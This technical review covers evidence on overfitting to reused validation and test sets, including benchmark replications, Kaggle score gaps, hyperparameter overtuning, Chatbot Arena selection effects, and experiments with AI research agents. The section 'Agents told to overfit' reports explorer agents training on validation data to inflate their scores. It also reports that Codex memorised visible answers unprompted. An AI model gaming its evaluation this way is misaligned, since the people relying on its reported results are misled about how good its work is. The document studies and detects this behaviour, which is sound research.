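For about a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few public datasets without safeguards such as the Ladder or Thresholdout. If this tuning had caused as much overfitting as the theoretical worst case, much of the progress reported in those years would not have been real. Two groups tested this in 2019, one by collecting new images and the other by using scores that Kaggle had withheld from its contestants. Both found far less overfitting than the worst case, but their strongest evidence is about accuracy on large datasets rather than log scores on small ones.

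### New images for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new sets of images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the images that belonged to each class. Researchers had long chosen models by their scores on the original images, so the originals had become validation sets, and the new images serve as test sets.

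Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

| Dataset | Model | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (oldest method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
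| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point, which is too small to explain these drops. So either the models had adapted to the original images or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to test whether adaptation had inflated scores on the original images. The newer models' lead grew on the new images. Each point of improvement on the original images went with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Adaptation should have shrunk the lead, because the newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the original images and their scores should have been inflated the most.

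The figure of 1.7 looks more impressive than it is, because a model near 100 per cent has less room to fall. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

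Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Making all the images harder raises μ, which lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier and preserves the ranking. On this scale, the oldest and the best CIFAR-10 models in the table both fall by 0.45, as expected if the new images were harder for every classifier. On ImageNet, AlexNet falls by 0.31 and the best model by 0.36, so any extra loss among newer models is small.

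The ranking was less stable among the top models. On ImageNet, the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. The two had been 0.4 points apart on the original images, and both scored 72.2 per cent on the new ones. The ranking's overall stability is therefore evidence about models that differ by several points, but most decisions late in a keep-or-revert search are between models with nearly equal scores.

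### Why the new images were harder

The paid workers often disagreed about whether an image belonged to a class. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for the class, and built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. The version used for the results above had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original images' 0.71, but accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original set. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the version with an average frequency of 0.85 and rose by 2.1 points on the version with 0.93. Although all three versions contained correctly labelled images, the choice of version changed accuracy by about 14 points.

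The large drop in accuracy is still odd, because the new images had almost the same selection frequencies as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias to error in measuring those frequencies. For example, an image that 60 per cent of all workers would pick might be picked by eight of the ten who see it, and so look easier than it is. If hard images outnumber easy ones in the pool, more hard images will be mistaken for easier ones than the reverse, and the new set will be harder than it appears from its measured frequencies. For the same reason, the winner of a noisy comparison looks better than it is.

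Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing this would require new data from exactly the same source as the original data.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions usually provide such data. Kaggle shuffles the held-out cases and splits them into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores stay hidden until the end. If the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so any gap between the two scores must come from adaptation or sampling error. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

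In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within 2 points of zero and was positive about as often as negative. Adaptation should be strongest among the submissions with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10 per cent in the four largest competitions. The gap reached about 1 point in two of these, and the public scores were higher than the private ones in only one of the two. Gaps larger than expected by chance were more common among the top submissions, which suggests mild overfitting.

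Five competitions had larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. In another, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people. The remaining three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 cases. With sets this small, a large gap may be only noise, so these three competitions do not demonstrate adaptation either. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 held-out cases to protect against it. AutoStan's validation sets had between 30 and 200 cases.

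### Competitions scored by the log score

Of the 120 competitions, 29 used a log score, 15 of them for yes-or-no outcomes and 14 for outcomes with several classes. Roelofs and colleagues found much the same pattern in these as in the competitions scored by accuracy. Public and private scores agreed closely in most of them, and the average gaps centred on zero, apart from a few outliers.

This evidence is weaker because Kaggle released only the total score of each submission. For accuracy, the total is enough to calculate the sampling error, since every prediction is either right or wrong. But the same total log score can come from many moderate penalties or a few very large ones, which have very different sampling errors. Roelofs and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the greater scatter among the top submissions came from overfitting or noise.

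Most of these competitions had thousands of public cases, and some had over a million. A contest to tell icebergs from ships in radar images had only 674, and contestants made 42,936 submissions. Even so, its public and private scores agreed well overall. This contest is Kaggle's closest match to a long search on a small set with a log score. However, the submissions came from many separate teams, while an automated search returns every score to the same agent. The outliers include the cervical cancer competition from which Whitehill extracted the labels. Its organisers had released the test data in two stages, which could also explain a gap between its public and private scores.

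### Similar models make similar errors

The usual bounds add up each model's chance of a misleading score. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this counts the same risk many times when models make the same errors. If one model's score is accurate and a second model agrees with it on nearly every image, the second score can be wrong only because of the few images on which they differ.

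Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two classifiers were on average both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their errors were independent. All 66 were right on 28 per cent of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 5 per cent.

If every measured accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images must be within 1 point of the true value, with 95 per cent confidence, the ordinary bound allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance. A bound that uses the similarity between models allows about four times as many. For a fixed number of models, though, it shrinks the guaranteed error by only about 5 per cent, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

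Similarity between models helps more with ranking, because an easy sample of images raises all the scores together. If two classifiers are each 75.6 per cent accurate and agree on 85 per cent of the images, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors in their scores. Under the earlier rule, correlation multiplies the winner's expected luck by √(1 − ρ), so the luck falls by more than a third. Mania and colleagues also examined an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen candidates, with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent, agreed on 97.5 per cent of the images, compared with about 94 per cent if their errors had been independent. This again implies a correlation of about 0.6.

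### Many classes make chance gains harder

Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the answer in a yes-or-no task but leaves 999 possibilities in a task with 1,000 classes. Picking the best of many sets of random guesses also gains less with more classes, because their accuracy varies less. On 10,000 labels, the standard deviation of that accuracy is 0.5 points with two classes but only 0.03 points with 1,000.

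Feldman and colleagues prove that a searcher who starts with no knowledge of the labels, and receives k accuracy scores on n points with m classes, can exceed chance by at most about

√( k / (nm) ),

ignoring logarithms and provided that k is below about n/m. The number of scores needed for a given false gain therefore grows at least in proportion to m. For their own efficient procedure, it grows with m².

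Real searchers do know something about the labels. A good classifier narrows most images down to a few plausible classes, and the most effective attack on ImageNet chose only among these, so the relevant m is closer to two than to 1,000. Many Kaggle competitions had only two classes and still showed little overfitting, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests another explanation, that a short description can capture a successful strategy.

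### Overtuning on small datasets

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven published collections of tuning experiments, in which a program tries many settings of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score. They asked whether the search had replaced a better setting with a worse one. Let e₁ be the test error of the first setting tried, e* the lowest test error among all the settings that were ever in the lead, and e the test error of the final winner. Then

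relative overtuning = (e − e*) / (e₁ − e*).

If the error starts at 20 per cent, a later leader has 15 per cent and the final winner has 16 per cent, relative overtuning is 0.2. The search lost a fifth of its gain. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

About 60 per cent of the searches had no overtuning, 70 per cent had less than 0.1, and about 10 per cent had more than 1. These shares leave out the 38.5 per cent of searches that improved the test score by less than 0.001, where the ratio is unstable. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15 per cent of searches had severe overtuning.

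To find out what made overtuning worse, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 observations. With 5,000 observations instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about half as high, and when it occurred it was about a third smaller. Using repeated cross-validation instead of a single validation split reduced both the odds and the size by about 40 per cent. Flexible models were much more vulnerable than simple ones. Longer searches increased the risk, but the increase levelled off.

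Using the log score instead of accuracy raised the odds of overtuning by about 25 per cent but reduced its size by more than half. One plausible reason is that accuracy changes in steps, whereas the log score changes with every small change in the forecasts. A search that uses the log score therefore replaces its best model so far more often and makes more wrong replacements, but each one does less harm.

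All these searches chose their settings at random. Schneider and colleagues also tested two optimisers that use earlier scores to choose the next setting. Both overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Using earlier scores to guide the search therefore did not increase the harm from overtuning in this comparison, which used AUC, not the log score.

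The evidence for Dürr's suggestion of replacing the validation set from time to time is mixed. Drawing a new split for every setting reduced overtuning when the search used a single validation split and AUC, but slightly increased it when all the conditions tested were taken together.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much selection inflates the reported score. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and picked the best of 30 random settings either by accuracy on a separate validation set or by accuracy on the set they used for the final report. The table shows how many points the second method added to the reported accuracy for each of eight model types, averaged over 30 repetitions.

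| Benchmark | Examples available in total | Added accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

The inflation was generally larger on smaller datasets, but it affected all types of model similarly. The same type ranked first under both methods on every benchmark, and only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the extra accuracy disappeared.

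### The best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a rating for each language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

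To measure the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would beat the average by about 20 points.

The paper's own simulation gives much larger gains, but the text reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a published critique, uses simulations with identical models and puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size or less. The estimates differ partly because Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, and so counted some real improvement as part of the gain from choosing the best.

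According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the selection bias disappears quickly because people keep voting after a model's release. New votes do remove the bias if the rating gives little weight to the votes used to select the model. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

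New votes can't correct for a model that has specialised in the kind of question Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

### What carries over to small automated searches

As the earlier example of equal candidates showed, luck depends more on the size of the validation set than on the length of the search. Luck adds about seven times as much to the score of the best of 20 equal candidates on 200 points as it does to the best of 35,000 on 50,000 points. A few hundred rounds are therefore not alarming in themselves, but we can infer little about a search on 200 points from the mild results on ImageNet and the larger Kaggle competitions.

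An agent that repeatedly edits one model produces candidates that are more similar to each other than 66 published classifiers are, so their scores share more of the same luck. But the true differences between the candidates are also smaller, so even a modest amount of luck that they don't share can decide which one scores highest.

More detailed feedback weakens the protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that score models on several tasks. When users can weight the tasks as they like, many submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one releases new information. With a fixed number of tasks, the data needed for accurate best scores grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of tasks is proportional to log k, the data needed grows with √k.

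Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random ways to divide the questions between two models, then combined these by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records on the overall score, the combination falsely took first place in 49 per cent of trials on average. When it showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average rose to 95 per cent. They leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. AutoStan and autoresearch return a single validation score, which is safer than a breakdown by group or task.

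The choice of metric matters most for regression. All the log-score evidence from Kaggle and from Schneider and colleagues comes from classification, and Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether regression is worse. Regression lacks the large set of classes that makes chance gains harder, and its log score is sensitive to outliers. One outlier like those in AutoStan's training data would add about 1.4 nats to a normal forecast's average over 200 points, more than the agent gained in its whole search. Autoresearch is closer to the ImageNet studies because it scores each model on a long text and each prediction is a choice among thousands of tokens.

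## Research agents whose strategies were compressed to a few words

A search can overfit to a validation set only through choices that depend on that set. If a few words can describe all those choices, very little information from the set can have influenced the final model. In June 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu tested whether this explains why research agents overfit so little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, one agent developed a model using a validation set, a second compressed the first agent's strategy to 32 or 64 tokens, and a third tried to rebuild the model from those tokens alone.

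The explanation comes from *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), which defines a model's description length as the smallest number of bits that would let a referee reproduce it. The referee has been asleep since the test set was created, so they know everything discovered before then and nothing discovered since. Momentum is older than ImageNet, so "train with momentum 0.9" is enough to describe it. Batch normalisation is newer and needs a full explanation, because it may have become popular by raising scores on test sets like ImageNet's.

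Arora and Zhang wrote a 426-bit description of this kind for ResNet-152. From its length they calculated that the network's population error was at most 7.39 per cent, compared with 4.49 per cent measured on 50,000 images. An error here means that the right class was not among the network's five best guesses. The referee was only a thought experiment, since human experts can't forget what they have read. A fresh AI agent comes closer, because the only information it has about another agent's search is in its prompt.

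This explanation is compatible with Mania and colleagues' explanation that candidate models make similar errors, since agents that draw on the same few recipes will probably produce similar models.

### The counting bound

Suppose the message must come from a list of M messages, fixed before anyone uses the validation set. Each message determines one model once the training data and random seeds are fixed. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the validation set has n points.

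The proof has two steps. First, the model for any single message does not depend on the validation set, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of its score. Second, the M models count as candidates fixed in advance, so the chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most 2M exp(−2nε²), as before. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

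With probability at least 1 − δ, all M scores are within ε of their population values. The searcher can therefore look at the validation scores any number of times before it chooses a message.

For long messages the guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 messages of 32 tokens. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 6 percentage points with 50,000 validation examples and 19 with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it gives every string of tokens, including gibberish, the same weight, while the agents write in a narrow technical shorthand. A sharper version would replace ln M with a language model's log score for the message. If the shorthand averaged 3 nats per token, for example, the margin with 50,000 examples would fall to about 3 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build a suitable language model.

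### Rebuilding models from 32 tokens

All the agents were instances of Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, edited training code for up to several hundred rounds and received only a validation score for each model. Its instructions were neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." Each new best score counted as a checkpoint.

For every checkpoint, a second agent, the compressor, read the explorer's logs and code and wrote the short message. Other agents could check the draft for missing details and try to write code from it, in up to four rounds. The third agent, the reproducer, received the message, the training data and some starter code. It had no validation data, saw no scores and could not tune any settings. Bertran and colleagues then scored its model on the validation set and on a test set, which they call the holdout.

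They counted a rebuilt model as a match if its validation score was at most 5 per cent worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. With 32 tokens, 38 of 41 models matched:

| Task | Score | Validation points | Matches with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | Accuracy | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Synthetic gene-expression data | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | Accuracy | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
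| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Image generation | Squared error | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Which of two answers people prefer | Log score | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | Bits per byte | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same counts. The explorers' validation and test scores also stayed close on all eight tasks, so ordinary searching had produced little overfitting.

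A margin of 5 per cent is generous. Karpathy's agent lowered its bits per byte by 2.8 per cent overnight, so a reproducer could miss all of those changes and still count as a match. Bertran and colleagues also gave some reproducers a blank message, and on six tasks these did about as well as the explorer's first model. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank message reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on the test set, while the best models reached about 94 per cent. That gap is within the margin, as is the gap on the census data. Counting these two tasks and the first checkpoints of the other four, about 12 of the 41 models would probably have matched without any message. The gene-expression task is a better test, because reproducers with a blank message reached 62 per cent accuracy and the best models reached about 75 per cent.

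The most detailed example is a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default choices. Bertran and colleagues shortened its description in stages from 64 tokens to 4 and gave each version to five reproducers. At 16 tokens, the rebuilt models still did as well on the test set as the explorer's model. Those 16 tokens gave the model's size, optimiser, activation function and batch size, and a way of normalising the attention layers, in abbreviations such as "12L d768". The 8-token version omitted the batch size, the normalisation and the relative width of some layers, and the models rebuilt from it scored much worse.

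The example also shows that most of the 30 choices hardly mattered, or that a capable agent would make them anyway. A short message can rely on a lot of shared knowledge. For the film reviews, the message named DistilBERT, a pretrained network with millions of parameters. Those parameters existed before the search began, so the search could only influence whether the message named DistilBERT.

### Knowledge from pretraining

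The bound holds only if the message is the reproducer's sole source of information about the validation set. Claude's pretraining may be another source. Unlike Arora and Zhang's referee, Claude has probably read years of papers whose recipes researchers had tuned on the public images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A few tokens could then prompt it to use knowledge that already depends on those images, and the token count would not reflect this dependence.

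Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The explorers needed many rounds to find their best models, and the rebuilt language models got worse when the message became too short. These results show that the agents had not memorized the best recipe, but some of the ideas they tried could still have come from earlier work on the same data. The small gap between validation and test scores doesn't rule this out, because for most tasks the two sets are random halves of the same public collection, and knowledge of that collection would raise both scores. The gene-expression data avoid this problem because they are synthetic. For real data, Bertran and colleagues suggest collecting new datasets after the model's training has ended.

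### One bit of feedback per model

In the second experiment, the explorer learned after each submission only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This one-bit Ladder differs from Blum and Hardt's original, which also releases a rounded score and requires a minimum improvement.

On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the test set as those with full scores, or slightly better. Each kind of feedback had only three runs per task, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents often choose between very different strategies and only need to know which one is better. If so, searches such as AutoStan and autoresearch could work nearly as well without giving the agent exact scores.

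Withholding them greatly improves the guarantee. Suppose that the explorer may submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. The model at the j-th improvement depends on the validation set only through the timing of the earlier improvements and its own. Since the first improvement always comes in round 1, the other j − 1 can fall in any of the remaining 49 rounds, and the number of possible histories is

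N = C(49, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 rounds from 49. Each history determines one model, so the two-step proof applies again, with histories in place of messages. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among the seven checkpoints. With 5,000 validation points, the margin is therefore

ε = √( ln(2N × 7/0.05) / 10,000 ).

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (percentage points) |
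|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The same calculation shows how much each restriction reduces the margin. If the explorer saw the exact accuracy of all 50 models, each score could take 5,001 values and the margin would be about 21 points. With one bit per model and no limit on improvements, the margin would be 6.1 points. Stopping after seven improvements lowers it to 4.7.

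For classification, a more precise version of Hoeffding's inequality narrows the margin further, because an accuracy near 100 per cent varies less from sample to sample than one near 50 per cent. The next table gives the margins for the last model in each classification task.

| Task | Validation points | Final accuracy (%) | Basic margin (points) | Sharper margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
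| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The observed gaps between validation and test accuracy were at most 1.9 percentage points, within the margins in all five tasks. The margins are narrow enough to confirm that the final models were better than some of the early ones, but too wide to confirm the improvements of a few tenths of a point that a search typically makes near its end. On a validation set of 200 data points, like AutoStan's larger ones, the basic margin at the seventh improvement would be 23 percentage points.

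The guarantee also depends on having a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi found a weakness in leaderboards with many criteria, and it remains even if users learn only which model is approximately the best.

### Why the certificates leave out the log score

These margins don't cover the three tasks scored by squared error, log score or bits per byte, because the proof requires scores with a fixed range. Mixing in 1 per cent of a uniform distribution, as described for the Ladder, would limit the penalty to 5.3 nats for a choice between two answers. With 5,000 validation points, the margin of 4.7 points would then become 0.25 nats. That is too wide to be useful, because the explorer's first model scored 0.67 nats on the test set and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.69.

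Language modelling is more promising because the validation text is long. If its five million tokens were independent, the earlier limit of 13.6 nats per token for a vocabulary of 8,192 would give a margin of about 0.02 nats per token at the seventh improvement. At four bytes per token, that is 0.007 bits per byte, compared with the roughly 0.028 bits per byte that Karpathy's agent gained in its overnight run. But tokens in the same document are related, so a valid margin would have to be wider.

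### Agents told to overfit

The compression explanation can be tested. If an explorer does well by exploiting particular validation examples, a reproducer with a short message and no access to those examples should not be able to match its performance.

To test this, Bertran and colleagues let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, they cut it to 500 images, five for each of 100 classes.

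Some explorers soon began to add the validation data to the training set, and others used it for a final round of training. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the test score. Reproducers then received messages of up to 128 tokens. Bertran and colleagues flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5 per cent better than the reproducer's.

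| Explorer's checkpoint | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score more than 10 per cent better than test score | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller gap or none | 6 | 58 |

Catching all 38 is less impressive than it sounds. A reproducer without validation data should score about the same on the validation and test sets, so it would have to beat the explorer's test score by about 5 per cent to escape a flag at one of these checkpoints. Some of the six apparent false alarms may also be real overfitting, since a gap of, say, 7 per cent is below the first threshold but above the second.

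The test needs no new data, so a developer who has no test set left could use it to find out whether an agent has trained on the validation examples. This may be more necessary with some agents than others. In the first Quran study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, Codex memorised visible answers without aggressive instructions, while Claude did not.

A search can also overfit in ways that are easy to describe. For example, the spurious bend at x = 0 in AutoStan's varying-slopes run can be described in a few tokens. A fresh agent could add it and get nearly the same validation score, so the compression test would not detect it. A successful rebuild is good evidence against memorised examples, but it doesn't rule out a few lucky choices.

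The size of the validation set determines how much harm such choices can do. Five yes-or-no choices allow 32 different messages. For a score between 0 and 1, the bound then limits the error to less than 1 percentage point with 50,000 validation examples, but to 13 percentage points with 200.

### Noise mistaken for overfitting

Research agents built on another company's model also overfitted less than their developers had expected. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 Kaggle competitions. Earlier agents had done worse when they searched for longer, which researchers had blamed on overfitting to the validation data. But those agents calculated their own validation scores, often on a different split of the data each time, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor model look good.

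Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside a tenth of the labelled data as a fixed validation set, hid its labels from the agents and scored every candidate outside their control. They kept another tenth to choose the final model. After 24 hours, the agents ranked above 71.8 per cent of the human leaderboard on average, and after 72 hours above 76.0 per cent. When the agents scored themselves, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3 per cent.

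This comparison changed several things at once, but a second one tests for overfitting directly. Choosing the final model by its score on the reused validation set worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the unused tenth, and in both cases the results kept improving with time. If the agents had been overfitting badly to the validation set, choosing by it should have given worse results as the search went on. Choosing by the test scores would still have gained about 4 percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents receive more computing power.

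## How often a self-improving agent accepts a false improvement

A search can finish with a good model even if some of the changes it accepted were useless or harmful. This matters little to someone who only wants the model, but more to someone who reads the log for ideas, as Karpathy did when he carried about 20 accepted changes over to a larger model. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues counted how many accepted changes were false, meaning they did not improve the population score.

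### Counting false improvements

The task, from the Covertype dataset, was to predict whether a plot of forest has one particular type of tree cover, using elevation, soil type and other features. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard classification pipeline in each of 200 rounds. Each change could alter at most two settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of input features. The score was accuracy, so higher is better here.

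Sun and colleagues reused one validation set of 2,000 or 10,000 cases throughout each run. A separate test set of 50,000 cases, which never influenced the search, supplied the true effect of each accepted change. They ran the search 30 times for each acceptance rule and each size of validation set. Four of the rules were:

- Best scorer: accept the candidate with the largest gain on the validation set, however small.
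- 5 per cent test: accept a gain only if it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.
- Bonferroni: divide the 5 per cent by 1,600, the largest possible number of comparisons in a run.
- REUSE, their own method: use a threshold that depends on the history of the search.

| Rule | Validation cases | Changes accepted in 30 runs | False | True final gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
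|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer | 2,000 | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Best scorer | 10,000 | 426 | 71 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| 5 per cent test | 2,000 | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5 per cent test | 10,000 | 243 | 3 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 194 | 0 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 177 | 0 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

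With 2,000 validation cases, 19 per cent of the best scorer's accepted changes were false, and every one of the 30 runs had at least one. With 10,000 cases the share only fell to 17 per cent, probably because the rule accepts any positive difference and some candidates are always about as good as the current pipeline. The mistakes were smaller with the larger set, where the worst single step lost 0.61 points instead of 0.89.

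These counts are approximate because the test set is also finite. If two pipelines disagree on 2 per cent of cases, the measured difference between them on 50,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. Some tiny improvements may therefore have been counted as false, and some worthless changes as true.

The ordinary 5 per cent test removed nearly all the false changes. It has no guarantee when a search reuses the same data, but it is easy to add to an existing loop. With 10,000 cases, it had the highest average final gain, although its lead over the best scorer and REUSE was well within the noise.

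### Why the final models were equally good

The best scorer made two or three false steps per run and still finished level with REUSE. Most of the false steps were small, and later improvements outweighed them. The limited choice of settings may also have helped. With 2,000 cases, 12 of the best scorer's 30 runs ended with a gain of 7.24, 7.34 or 7.37 points, which suggests that they reached the same few pipelines by different routes. A false step could do more lasting harm in a search that rewrites a whole program, where later changes build on earlier ones.

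This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer REUSE if only the final classifier matters. But the best scorer's log is a poor guide to which changes work. It lists 13 accepted changes per run, of which two or three are false, and the validation scores that would normally identify the false ones are the same scores that led to their acceptance.

Four REUSE runs with 2,000 cases raised that rule's average gain from 6.5 to 7.02 points. Those runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The median run gained 6.9 points with REUSE and 7.2 with the best scorer.

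### How REUSE decides

REUSE aims to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that every change accepted during a run is a real improvement. It handles each candidate in four steps:

1. Score the candidate and the current pipeline on the same validation cases, and set aside the cases that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Count how many of the remaining M cases the candidate gets right. If the candidate is no better than the current pipeline, its chance of winning each of these cases is at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least that many heads in M fair coin flips. Statisticians call this a paired sign test.
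3. Accept the candidate if the p-value is below a limit that becomes stricter as the search goes on. If several candidates pass, accept the one with the largest gain.
4. Tell the language model only which candidate, if any, was accepted.

The last step makes the limit possible to calculate. As in the experiments with one-bit feedback, the language model's proposals can depend on the validation set only through past decisions, so each possible history of decisions leads to one fixed set of candidates. REUSE divides its 5 per cent error budget among all the histories that could have occurred. For the t-th test, after p acceptances and with K candidates per test, the share for each candidate is

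δ = 0.05 / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier tests. Each acceptance could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives the factor Kᵖ. The extra factor of K accounts for the candidates in the current test. The first two factors keep the total within budget however long the search runs, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

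Take the fourth test, after two acceptances, with one candidate per test. The two acceptances could have fallen among the first three tests in three ways, so

δ = 0.05 / (20 × 12 × 3) = 0.000069.

Half of this goes to the sign test, and the other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sign test's p-value can therefore be at most 0.000035. If the two pipelines differ on 100 of the 2,000 validation cases, the candidate has to win at least 71 of them, a measured gain of 2.1 percentage points. An ordinary 5 per cent test would require 59 wins, or 0.9 points.

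| Test | Possible histories | Limit for the p-value | Wins needed out of 100 | Measured gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, one candidate | 1 | 0.00625 | 63 | 1.3 |
| 4th, after two acceptances, one candidate | 3 | 0.000035 | 71 | 2.1 |
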